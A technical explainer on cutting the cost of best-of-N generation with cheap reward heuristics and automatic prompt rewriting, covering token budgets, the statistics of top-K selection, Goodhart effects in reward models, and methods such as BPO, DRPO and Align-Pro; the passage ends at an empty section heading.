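# Cheap reward heuristics and prompt rewriting as filters before expensive generation

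## What is filtered, when, and what it saves

A large language model writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and picks each token partly by chance, so the same prompt gives better responses on some runs than on others. Developers can generate several responses, score them and show the user only the best one, but this multiplies the computing bill. Cheap filtering aims to lower that bill by using a quick, rough score to discard weak candidates before an expensive model uses more tokens on them. The candidates may be rewritten versions of the user's prompt, half-written responses, or finished responses that still need careful scoring.

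Researchers classify all of this as inference-time alignment. Alignment here means making a model's responses fit what people want from them. Developers usually do this through further training, which changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference-time methods leave the weights unchanged and use extra computation each time someone uses the model. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (Wang, Wang and Nie, 2025) attributes the growing interest in this extra computation to a shortage of new, high-quality training data.

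### Reward models and best-of-N

To pick the best of several responses, a program needs a number for each, and the number usually comes from a reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which of the two they prefer. They then take a language model, give it an output that produces a single number instead of the next token, and train it until preferred responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. The standard link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry formula:

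P(people prefer response A to response B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward model's score for a response to the given prompt, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores mean even odds. A one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance that people prefer A, and a two-point lead means about 88%.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the constant can vary from prompt to prompt. The training pairs therefore determine how two responses to one prompt compare, but not whether a response scoring 3 on one prompt is better than a response scoring 2 on another. This is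 harmless when all the candidates answer the same prompt, but it is a reason for care when the candidates are themselves different prompts.

Best-of-N is the simplest use of a reward model. The response model, the large model that answers the user, generates N responses to the prompt, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. The method needs no extra training and works with almost any model, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes, because the reward model only has to rank finished text. That includes models available only through an API. *Safety Game* (2025), a paper on aligning models without access to their internals, calls choosing among a finite set of candidates the dominant pattern for inference-time deployment.

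The drawback is that somebody pays for N responses and the user reads only one. Practical values of N run from 4 to 128, according to *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024), but matching the best results of further training may take 1,000 to 60,000. Providers charge full price for the responses a developer discards. OpenAI's API has a setting that returns several responses to one request, and the bill covers the tokens in all of them, according to the API reference page *Create chat completion*. OpenAI's newer models reject this setting, so N candidates require N separate requests. Tokens a model writes also cost more than tokens it reads. Anthropic's *Claude 4* announcement in May 2025 priced Claude Opus 4 at $15 per million tokens read and $75 per million written.

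### Before, during or after generation

A filter can act before the response model has written anything. A prompt optimiser (a model or procedure that rewrites the user's prompt to get a better response) produces N versions of the prompt. A top-K filter then ranks them by a score that takes little compute and passes the best K to the response model. The score predicts how good a response each prompt would produce. HIA, the system in *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), works this way. The response model generates no tokens for rejected prompts. But the prediction is limited, since even a well-chosen prompt can lead to a poor response on a given run.

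Partial responses give a filter more evidence. The response model starts all N responses, the program pauses it after some number of tokens, and only the responses with the best scores so far are finished, as in the Speculative Rejection method of Sun and colleagues. The tokens already generated for the abandoned responses are wasted. The scores may also mislead, because reward models are normally trained on complete responses and a response that starts badly may improve.

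Once the responses are finished, filtering can no longer save generation, but it can still save judging, which can take a lot of compute. A reward model reads a response and outputs one number. An LLM judge is a strong general-purpose model with grading instructions in its prompt, and it often writes a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. The reasoning improves accuracy. Xu and colleagues cite results on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a scorer notices small changes in content and ignores changes in style. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a leading reward model of its day, picked the better response 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while DeepSeek-R1, working as a judge, did so 78.9% of the time.

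Xu and colleagues get some of that accuracy without running the judge on every pair. They train a quick model that compares two responses and estimates how far the pair lies from its training data. They keep the quick model's verdict unless that estimate passes a threshold, in which case they send the pair to the judge. The estimate deliberately excludes uncertainty that comes from people disagreeing about which response is better, because a stronger judge can't do much to resolve it. With the same number of calls to the judge, this routing beat sending pairs at random, both on reward-model benchmarks and when the verdicts were used to train a model. The system is for training rather than serving users, and it discards nothing, but it saves computation the way a filter does, by sending only some of the pairs to the judge.

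In Anthropic's own testing, Claude Opus 4 scored 72.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. It scored 79.4% when Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests in the code repository, and used an internal scoring model to choose among the rest. Anthropic gives only one figure for the whole procedure, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the tests, the scoring model, or the extra attempts.

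### Ways for a score to be cheap

Whether a filter loses anything depends on how two scores compare. The cheap score determines what the filter discards. The reference score is more trusted but more expensive, and would determine the choice if budget were not a constraint. The same reward model can provide the reference score when the filter works on prompts, and the cheap score when an LLM judge provides the reference score.

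Some low-compute scores use no trained model. Anthropic's check against visible tests is one such rule, and a length limit would be another. Rules take almost no compute to run, but they capture only what someone can write down in advance. Other scores come from a small model used in place of a large one, like the 8-billion-parameter reward model above. That model holds much less knowledge than a frontier judge and writes no reasoning.

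A filter can also save compute by scoring less text. Speculative Rejection scores only the opening of each response, using an ordinary full-size reward model. HIA's heuristic reward models use none of the response, predicting the reward from only the prompt and the response model's name. They have 500 million parameters each, the same as the reference reward models they imitate, so the scoring itself takes hardly any less compute. HIA's saving comes from not having to generate a response before scoring.

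These differences affect the kind of error to expect. A small model that scores a complete response may misjudge it. A score based only on the prompt is a prediction about a response that hasn't been written yet, and a larger scoring model would not remove that uncertainty.

### A token budget

Suppose a developer wants the best of 16 responses, each 512 tokens long. Without a filter, best-of-16 generates 16 × 512 = 8,192 tokens. If a filter evaluates all 16 responses after 128 tokens and stops 12 of them, those 12 use 12 × 128 = 1,536 tokens and the other four use 4 × 512 = 2,048. The total is 3,584 tokens, 56% fewer. At the launch price of Claude Opus 4, the output tokens would cost about 27 cents instead of 61.

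If N candidates are each L tokens long, a filter that keeps K of them at token t saves a fraction (1 − K/N) × (1 − t/L) of the tokens. In the table, N is 16, K is 4, and only t varies.

| When the filter acts | Tokens the response model writes | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation, on prompts | 2,048 | 75% |
| At token 128 | 3,584 | 56% |
| At token 256 | 5,120 | 38% |
| After generation | 8,192 | none |

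Stricter filtering has limited benefit. If just one response survives the check at token 128, the total falls only to 2,432 tokens, because generating the 16 openings already takes 2,048. Saving much more requires filtering earlier, when there is less text to judge.

This count omits, among other things, the tokens used to write the prompts. If each of the 16 rewritten prompts runs to 256 tokens, the prompt optimiser writes 4,096 tokens before the response model starts. At equal prices per token, the 75% saving in the table shrinks to 25%. Nakamura and colleagues argue that prompt optimisers are often small enough to run locally or cheaply, which would make the problem minor. In their main experiments, however, the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote both the prompts and the responses, with 128 prompts of up to 256 tokens for as few as one response. At the cap, those prompts total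 32,768 tokens, as many as 64 full-length responses. Their comparison between methods is still fair, since the rival methods that rewrote prompts had the same allowance, but a developer deciding whether to rewrite prompts at all would have to count those tokens.

The compute used for scoring is missing too. Nakamura and colleagues treat it as negligible, which is reasonable for models of 500 million parameters. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025), which uses best-of-N to repair damage from watermarking, identifies reward-model scoring as the main source of added delay and treats that delay as fixed regardless of response length. The reward model always outputs one number, but it still has to process the whole response, and Sun and colleagues describe compute that grows with the square of the response's length. Their assumption is safer for long responses, and a filter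 that scores partial responses several times repeats this computation.

Memory also limits how many responses can be generated at once. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, one H100 graphics processor could hold 120 complete responses in progress, and each doubling of N beyond that doubled the number of processors needed. According to the watermarking paper, responses to an identical prompt can share the memory that stores the prompt. Using sixteen different rewrites would lose most of that sharing.

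Filtering can make the user wait longer even when it cuts the bill, because the response model cannot start until the prompt optimiser and the cheap score have finished. Best-of-N takes barely longer than a single response if there is enough hardware to generate the N responses in parallel. Filters that act partway through a response may also save less with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the visible answer. OpenAI's limit on response length counts both. By the time the filter has 128 tokens of the answer to score, the developer may have paid for thousands of tokens of reasoning.

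### What the studies mean by alignment quality

Savings matter only if the responses stay good, and studies of low-compute filtering measure response quality in several ways. The most common measure is the reward model's own score. For example, Sun and colleagues raised N in ordinary best-of-N until its reward matched their method's, then compared the hardware each needed.

Nakamura and colleagues measure how close a response comes to the attribute values the user wants, such as verbosity 1 and complexity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reward models estimate the same attributes in the response. If the estimates are 2 and 3, the response is at distance 1 from the goal, its largest single error is 1, and it does not count as an exact match. A higher attribute value is not necessarily better, because a response can be too complex for the request as well as too simple.

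Another measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model picks one method's response over another's. Sun and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, compared responses with those from best-of-120, and also reported a length-corrected win rate. Human judgements are rarely used as a final test. They mostly contribute indirectly, through the ratings and preferences used to train the reward models.

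A filter may lose almost nothing in reward score even when the reward model is a poor guide to what people want, and a study that reports only reward scores cannot show this. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) gives an example from grade-school mathematics problems, where every answer is either right or wrong. As N grew, the score of the selected responses kept rising, while their accuracy rose to a peak and then fell. This is called overoptimisation, which means selecting so hard on an imperfect score that true quality stops improving or gets worse. It is harder to detect in most requests to a language model, because they have no answer key.

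## How accurate a cheap score must be

A score that takes little compute can be wrong about most candidates and still make a good filter. A calculation with idealised scores shows that the accuracy it needs depends mainly on how many candidates the filter keeps.

Suppose the candidates' reference scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a score of 1.3 is 1.3 standard deviations better than the average candidate's. The cheap score follows the same distribution and has correlation ρ with the reference score, where ρ is 1 for a perfect substitute and 0 for a useless one. At ρ = 0.5, the cheap score accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the reference score.

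### Keeping one candidate

Write R for a candidate's reference score and C for its cheap score. If the two are jointly normal, then

R = ρC + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is another standard normal variable, independent of C. A filter that keeps the candidate with the highest C learns nothing about Z, so the winner's Z averages zero. Its expected reference score is therefore ρ × e(N), where e(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws.

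No exact general formula for e(N) exists. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.42 for 8, and its fitted curve gives 1.77 for 16 and 2.59 for 128. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give an approximation simple enough for a pocket calculator, e(N) ≈ (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴, which matches the fitted curve to two decimal places at N = 16 and N = 128.

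With 128 candidates and ρ = 0.5, a filter that keeps one candidate has an expected gain of 0.5 × 2.59, or about 1.30 standard deviations. Picking the best of six or seven candidates by the reference score would give about the same gain. For any N, the filter's expected gain is ρ times that of perfect selection, so at ρ = 0.5 it gets half the available improvement.

### Keeping several and choosing again

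Most filters pass on K candidates, and the reference score determines the final choice among them. Nagaraja and David (1994), in *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics*, study the highest value of one variable among the K items that rank highest on another. With a top-K filter, that value is the reference score of the final choice.

With K = 16, N = 128 and ρ = 0.5, the 16 highest cheap scores average about 1.63, so the survivors' reference scores average ρ times that, or 0.82. The filter removes some of the variation, so the standard deviation of those reference scores falls slightly, to about 0.89. Picking the best of the 16 adds roughly 0.89 × 1.77 = 1.58, for a total of about 2.4. The best of 16 randomly chosen candidates would average 1.77, and the best of all 128 by reference score would average 2.59.

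The table repeats the calculation for other values, always with 128 candidates. The entries for K = 4 and K = 16 are approximations, accurate to about 0.01.

| Correlation ρ | Keep 1 | Keep 4 | Keep 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 1.24 | 1.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 1.65 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 2.01 | 2.40 |
| 0.7 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 2.54 |

A filter that keeps one candidate needs a cheap score with a correlation of 0.9 to reach 90% of the gain from scoring everything. The required correlation falls to about 0.7 if the filter keeps four candidates and to about 0.43 if it keeps 16.

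The filter can do this well without always keeping the best candidate. At ρ = 0.5 and K = 16, it discards the best of the 128 in a little under half of runs. In those runs, the best survivor falls short by only about 0.45 standard deviations, because the next-best candidates are usually almost as good. Joshi and Nagaraja (1995), in *Joint distribution of maxima of concomitants of subsets of order statistics*, analyse the best survivor and the best discarded item together, and show how to choose K so that the best survivor is close to the overall best.

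A filter that scores prompts before any response is written can't predict the chance variation between responses, which limits how high ρ can be. Suppose a quarter of the variance in reference scores comes from differences between prompts and the rest from chance during generation. Even a perfect predictor of each prompt's average score would then have a correlation of only √0.25 = 0.5 with the score of a single response. A filter with that correlation does poorly if it keeps one prompt but works fairly well if it keeps 16.

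### Why a weak score usually does no harm

Even at ρ = 0.1 the filter in the table beats random choice. This holds well beyond normal distributions. Suppose each candidate's reference score is

R = f(C) + noise

where f never decreases, and the noise is independent of the cheap scores and drawn separately from one distribution for every candidate. Then keeping the top K by cheap score is never worse on average than keeping a random K, however weak the score.

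The proof uses coupling, a technique that compares two random procedures by giving them the same random draws. We rank the filter's K survivors from highest to lowest cheap score, and do the same with K candidates chosen at random from the same pool. Because the filter kept the K highest scores in the pool, its candidate at each rank has a cheap score at least as high as the random candidate at that rank. We then draw K noise values and give the first to both top-ranked candidates, the second to both second-ranked candidates, and so on. Sharing the noise doesn't change either group's distribution of outcomes, because all the noise comes from one distribution and is independent of the cheap scores.

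Each of the filter's survivors now has a reference score at least as high as its partner's, so the best survivor is at least as good as the best of the random group. This is true for every set of noise draws, and therefore on average. If the cheap score carries no information, f is flat and the two groups do equally well.

The result holds on average, so a filtered group can still do worse than a random one on any single request. It also doesn't account for costs. At ρ = 0.1 and K = 16, the filter's gain of 1.92 matches the gain from taking the best of 22 or 23 unfiltered responses. If producing and scoring 128 candidates costs more than generating six or seven extra responses, the developer would do better to generate the extra responses.

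### How a filter can lose to random choice

A top-K filter can do worse than a random K only if one of the assumptions in the proof fails. This can happen when the selected prompts are near-duplicates. If a particular phrasing raises the score, the 16 best-scoring prompts may be paraphrases of each other and produce much the same response, so choosing the best of the 16 responses is little better than taking any one of them.

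If the survivors share a fraction s of their variance, the gain from choosing among them is multiplied by √(1 − s). In the example with ρ = 0.5 and K = 16, the filter falls behind 16 independent random candidates only when s exceeds about 64%, but at ρ = 0.1 it falls behind at 17%. Because a weak score gives only a small advantage, a developer who uses one should check that the survivors are really different, or remove duplicates before applying the filter.

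The other failure is a loss of spread, since some heuristic scores may favour safe candidates, which are rarely bad or excellent. Suppose that filtering raises the mean reference score by 0.2 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to 0.85. The best of K survivors then has an expected score of 0.2 + 0.85 × e(K), compared with e(K) for the best of K random candidates.

| Survivors K | Filtered | Random |
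|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| 16 | 1.70 | 1.77 |

Filtering beats random selection while e(K) is below 0.2/0.15, or 1.33, which holds up to K = 6, and does worse from K = 7. A filtered candidate is more likely than a random one to beat the average (59% against 50%) but less likely to score above 2 (1.7% against 2.3%). With one survivor, only the average matters, but with 16 the winner comes from the top of the range, where the filter leaves fewer candidates. Nakamura and colleagues' results for HIA show a crossover of this kind.

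A filter can narrow the spread and still win. In the earlier example with ρ = 0.5, the spread also fell, to 0.89, but the mean rose by 0.82. If the mean rose by 0.5 and the spread fell to 0.85, filtering would win for any K up to 1,000. The proof fails here because the noise is smaller for candidates with high cheap scores. It would still hold with unequal noise if a higher cheap score always raised the chance of passing every quality threshold, including the highest. Comparing only the averages of filtered and unfiltered candidates can't detect the problem, so the developer has to compare the best of K from each group, at the K the system will use.

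### Why overall correlation misleads

Developers often report a single correlation between a heuristic score and a trusted reference score, calculated over many prompts. This correlation can be high even when the heuristic score doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt. Some prompts are easy and get good responses from almost any model, while others are hard, so a score that only measures how easy a prompt is will still correlate with the reference score.

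*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured the effect on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models, with four responses to each prompt. An LLM judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within a prompt. Choosing by the judge's score captured 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice. The rule derived above, that the share captured equals ρ, predicts 27% from the within-prompt correlation and 47% from the overall one.

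Coarse scoring was part of the problem, since the judge gave both responses the same score in 67% of pairs. When Landesberg had the judge compare two responses directly in a best-of-2 test, the share captured rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. However, finding a winner among N responses by knockout takes N − 1 judge calls.

Even a correlation measured within one prompt can mislead, because it counts mistakes among poor candidates as much as mistakes among good ones. Suppose one filter score ranks the below-average candidates correctly but orders the above-average ones at random, and a second score does the reverse. Both have a correlation of 0.82 with the reference score. If only one of 128 candidates is kept, filtering by the second score always keeps the best one, for a gain of 2.59. Filtering by the first keeps a random above-average candidate, for a gain of 0.80. Keeping 16 candidates raises the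 first score's result to about 2.1, because the reference score can then be used to choose the best of them.

The best candidate is harder to identify when the number of candidates, N, is larger. Unless the two scores are perfectly correlated, the chance that the same candidate ranks first on both falls towards zero as N grows, as *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* describes.

### Errors among the highest scores

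Selecting candidates by an imperfect score also favors those the score overrates. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. In their simplest model, the measure is the true goal plus normally distributed noise, so a candidate with a very high measure probably has both high quality and noise that raised its score.

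For a cheap score of this form with ρ = 0.5, the noise has three times the variance of the reference score. The winner among 128 has an average cheap score of 5.19, of which 1.30 is quality and 3.89 is noise. Manheim and Garrabrant say that any inexact measure has this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates it with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone, and calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Here the correction is to divide each score by four, which gives an estimate of the winner's quality that is right on average but leaves the ranking unchanged. The correction changes which candidates survive only when some scores are noisier than others, for example when the filter scores more of one response than of another.

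Regressional error of this kind makes selection less effective but doesn't make extra selection harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) shows that with independent normal noise, the true score should always rise along with the imperfect one. In the paper's experiments the true score rose and then fell, so regressional error wasn't the only cause.

One possibility is extremal Goodhart, Manheim and Garrabrant's term for cases where the relationship between measure and goal changes at extreme values. Their example is an instrument that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. A reward model may have a similar problem with responses unlike any in its training data.

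Errors can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the cheap score is exactly right for 99 candidates in 100, and a glitch adds a huge amount to the score of the other one. Suppose also that glitches vary so much in size that the candidate with the largest glitch wins regardless of quality. A filter that keeps one candidate then gains e(N) when no glitch occurs and nothing on average when one does, so its expected gain is 0.99ᴺ × e(N). This is 0.99 at N = 4 and 1.50 at N = 16, and it peaks at about 1.53 near N = 24. Adding more candidates after that makes the result worse, and the expected gain falls to 0.72 at N = 128.

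Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version for selection by threshold, which accepts anything whose measured score is high enough. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted candidates back to that of unselected ones. If the error has very light tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit. A very high score can come from excellent quality or from one enormous error, and under heavy tails the error becomes by far the more likely explanation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the tail of the error determines whether selecting too hard is useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form).

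Keeping several candidates protects well against rare glitches. In the example above, a filter that keeps 16 of 128 candidates lets through one or two glitched ones on average, along with the best of the correctly scored ones. If the reference score does not have the same glitches, the final gain returns to about 2.59.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, reach a similar conclusion about the worst case. They assume that a reward model's average squared error, ε², is small over the responses a language model normally produces. They then prove that when best-of-N keeps k of N responses, the best one kept can fall short of the ideal response by at least the order of ε√(N/k), up to the maximum possible loss. A small average error offers limited protection because the error may be concentrated in a few responses, and a larger N makes it more likely that one of them is generated.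 Keeping 16 responses instead of one lowers this bound by a factor of four, but Di and colleagues have no guarantee that best-of-N achieves it.

Tests of actual reward models give some evidence against heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores were approximately normal. If one text in 100 had produced a large glitch, about 160 would have appeared. The result for 30,000 sequences of random tokens was ambiguous, but filters rarely have to score such text. The tests measured the rewards, not the errors in them, and included only two fairly small models.

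Light tails are also not enough when the errors depend on quality, which Kwa and colleagues believe they do in practice. They describe a score that is exact for candidates more than one standard deviation from average quality and has normal noise with a variance of 4 for the rest. The noise has light tails and averages zero at every level of quality. Yet the very highest scores almost all go to middling candidates with large positive noise, because reaching such a score on quality alone is far rarer. As the threshold rises, the average quality of those selected approaches 1 standard deviation above average, because the best of the middling candidates need the least noise to pass. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but either way quality stops improving however hard the filter selects. They suggest that this kind of dependence probably explains the downward curves in *Scaling Laws for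 Reward Model Overoptimization*. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the mathematics to errors that are not independent of the goal.

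## Rewriting prompts automatically to improve responses

A filter that works on prompts can only choose among the rewrites that a prompt optimiser produces. *Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who typed "Tell Me About Harry Potter". The rewriter turned this into a request for a detailed overview of the franchise, covering its origins, main characters, magical world and themes. The response model then writes a fuller answer.

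The BPO method rewrites each request separately. Other prompt optimisers search once for a fixed instruction that the developer adds before every request of the same kind. A fixed instruction adds only a few tokens to each request, and the developer can read it before using it. It suits tasks with similar inputs, such as sorting film reviews, but may work poorly when requests vary.

Cheng and colleagues compared BPO with OPRO, a method in which a language model writes instructions and then tries to improve them using their scores on example requests. They ran OPRO for 200 steps in each of eight categories of request. Its instructions lowered the scores GPT-4 gave to responses in more than half of the categories, while BPO raised scores in most of them. One of OPRO's instructions for summarising was "Can you summarize the advantages and disadvantages of this technique?", which is useless for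 passages that don't describe a technique.

Rewriting request by request also gives a filter such as HIA, the subject of the next section, fresh candidates each time.

### Black-Box Prompt Optimization

BPO learns to rewrite prompts from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, which developers normally use to train a reward model or the response model itself. Cheng and colleagues sampled 15,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, from four public datasets, and kept 14,395 after filtering. People supplied the preferences in three of the datasets, and GPT-4 supplied them in the fourth.

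ChatGPT then compared each pair of responses and rewrote the prompt to make a model more likely to produce something like the better one. It was instructed to keep all the original information and not to add overly detailed constraints taken from the better response. This produced about 14,000 pairs of original and rewritten prompts.

Finally, Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to reproduce the rewrites. The training minimises

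L = −(1/N) Σ log P(xₜ | original prompt, x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where x₁ to x_N are the tokens of the rewritten prompt. In use, the rewriter sees only the user's prompt. It adds whatever kind of detail tended to separate good responses from bad ones in its training data, and no reward model checks the result.

The test used 732 requests from four collections. For each request, a judge model compared a response model's answer to the rewritten prompt with its answer to the original. The table shows the share of wins minus the share of losses, averaged over the four collections. All the response models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

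| Response model | GPT-4 as judge | Claude v1.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +22.0 | +19.3 |
| GPT-4 | +10.1 | +9.2 |
| Claude 2 | +8.8 | +7.1 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | +17.4 | +10.5 |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | +18.1 | +11.7 |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | +16.8 | +6.7 |

The first figure is the lead of wins over losses, about 54% to 32% with the rest ties, though Cheng and colleagues describe it as a 22% increase in win rate. With GPT-4, the rewritten prompts' lead came mostly from one collection, where they won 51% to 23%. In the other three collections, the lead was between 2 and 6 points.

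The judge's instructions may account for part of these leads. They listed depth and level of detail among the qualities to reward, and the rewriter often adds requests for both. The judge was also told to ignore length, but a length-corrected win rate would be better evidence.

The preference pairs seem to matter. When GPT-3.5-turbo rewrote prompts without seeing any of these pairs, its rewrites beat the original prompts by only 4.6 points, and they lost to them by 55.6% to 36.9% on one collection of expert-written requests.

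Cheng and colleagues also compared BPO with further training of the response model, using two sizes of an open model called Vicuna. BPO beat reinforcement learning against a reward model by 13.8 and 7.9 points. It led direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model directly on preference pairs, by 0.2 and 0.9 points, effectively a tie. BPO and DPO worked well together, giving Vicuna a lead of about 30 points over its original version.

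Writing a new prompt also takes time. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Generate, Classify! Low-Latency Prompt Optimization with Structured Complementary Prompt*, measured 2.14 seconds per request for BPO and 21.12 seconds for FIPO, a similar rewriter. Their alternative, LLPO, takes 0.01 seconds because it fills in a template instead of generating text. A small classifier chooses a value for each of the template's eight fields, which include audience, tone and output format.

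With GPT-4o as judge, LLPO beat the original prompts by an average of 15.1 points across five response models, and beat BPO by 8.6. Its lead over the original prompts ranged from +26.5 points for Claude Haiku 3.5 to −0.4 for Qwen2-7B. PAS, a rewriter that adds supplementary instructions, beat LLPO on four of the five models with the same judge, but a panel of five people ranked LLPO's responses first more often than those of PAS or FIPO. LLPO is less useful for filtering because it produces only one prompt per request, whereas a rewriter that samples its tokens can produce as many as the filter needs.

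### Searching once, with criteria that change

*Dynamic Rewarding with Prompt Optimization Enables Tuning-free Self-Alignment of Language Models* (Singla, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents DRPO, a method that searches for a prompt suited to one particular model. DRPO produces a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model reads before every request) and a set of worked examples. It optimises the examples first, then searches for the system prompt, starting from a basic one such as "You are a helpful assistant."

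At each step, the response model answers one of 180 sample requests under the current system prompt. GPT-4 Turbo selects the relevant criteria for that request, scores the response on each, and explains what is wrong with it. It then uses the explanation to write several revised system prompts. Beam search keeps the few that score best and continues from them.

The score is the average over the chosen criteria:

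R(response) = (1/m) × (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)

where m is the number of criteria GPT-4 Turbo chose for this request. Suppose a model with old training data confidently answers a question about today's news. It might score 1 for admitting the limits of its knowledge and 5 on nine other criteria, an average of 4.6. If only two of the ten criteria are relevant, including the one it failed, the average falls to 3 and the fault becomes visible. The prompt that DRPO found for GPT-3.5-turbo does include an instruction to acknowledge the limits of its knowledge.

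Beam search is an expensive top-K filter because every candidate prompt needs a response and an evaluation from GPT-4 Turbo. Singla and colleagues think optimising the prompt for each request would probably work better, but they consider the cost prohibitive, so they run one search per model. The criteria therefore change from request to request only during the search. Afterwards the system prompt is fixed except for two worked examples, which a program picks for their similarity to the request.

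GPT-4 Turbo scored responses to 800 test requests from 1 to 5. DRPO raised GPT-3.5-turbo's score from 4.14 to 4.55. It raised Mistral 7B, before any training to follow instructions, from 2.10 to 4.06, above the 3.66 that the instruction-trained version scored with a basic prompt. Llama 2 70B with DRPO also beat its instruction-trained version, but Llama 3 8B scored 3.88 with DRPO, below its instruction-trained version's 4.07.

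Most of the improvement came from the worked examples. For instruction-trained Mistral, the optimised system prompt alone scored 3.67, almost the same as the basic prompt, while the examples alone scored 4.04 and the two together 4.06. The system prompt helped GPT-3.5-turbo more, raising its score from 4.14 to 4.34 without examples. Choosing criteria for each request also helped, mainly in preparing the examples. Preparing them with every criterion for every request gave a score of 3.86.

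Two versions of GPT-4 Turbo provided both the search scores and the final test scores, so the method may partly have learned what GPT-4 Turbo scores highly. Singla and colleagues read the optimised prompts and found no severe problems.

### How close rewriting can get to fine-tuning

Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Align-Pro*, a paper presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, ask how much a developer loses by rewriting prompts instead of training the response model. Let x be the user's prompt, x′ a rewritten version and y a response. The value of a rewrite is

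R(x, x′) = the average of r(x, y) over the response model's responses y to x′

The response model receives the rewritten prompt x′, but the reward r depends on how well the response answers the original prompt x. HIA's heuristic reward models predict something close to R(x, x′).

Trivedi and colleagues start from an existing rewriter, ρ₀, and train it to make R as high as possible, minus a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from ρ₀, a measure of how far the trained rewriter has moved. The best rewriter under this rule is

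ρ*(x′ | x) ∝ ρ₀(x′ | x) × exp(R(x, x′)/λ)

If rewrite A's average reward is one point higher than rewrite B's, setting λ = 1 multiplies the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 2.7. Setting λ = 0.25 multiplies it by about 55.

Their main theorem limits the shortfall, which is the expected reward of an ideally fine-tuned model minus that of the unchanged model with the best rewriter in front of it:

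shortfall ≤ r_max × TV₁ + r_max × TV₂ − λ × KL

Here r_max is the highest possible reward. TV stands for total variation distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. TV₁ measures how much fine-tuning would change the model's responses to the user's own prompt, and no rewriter can reduce it. TV₂ measures how much the responses change when the starting rewriter rewrites the prompt. The last term accounts for the gain from training the rewriter.

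The bound follows from splitting the shortfall into two parts. The first is the increase in reward from fine-tuning the model on the original prompt, which is at most r_max × TV₁ if rewards range from 0 to r_max. The second is the reward lost, if any, when the unchanged model is given the rewritten prompt instead of the original. With the starting rewriter, this loss is at most r_max × TV₂. The trained rewriter must increase the reward by at least λ × KL over the starting one, because otherwise the penalty would outweigh the gain and training would have kept the starting rewriter.

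The theorem shows what the shortfall depends on, but it gives little practical assurance. Over a long response, modest differences at each token add up, and both distances can come close to 1. The bound is then at least about r_max, because the credit term can never exceed r_max, and the shortfall can never exceed r_max anyway.

The bound also doesn't help in choosing λ. As λ approaches zero, the rewriter converges to the best prompts available to it and the actual reward rises, but the credit term shrinks to zero. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that a large enough KL divergence could let the rewriter match fine-tuning. But the divergence results from training, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it gets that large.

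In experiments on three datasets, using small trained rewriters to revise prompts before passing them to Llama-3.1-8B gave higher average rewards and win rates than using Llama alone.

### Writing prompts for small models

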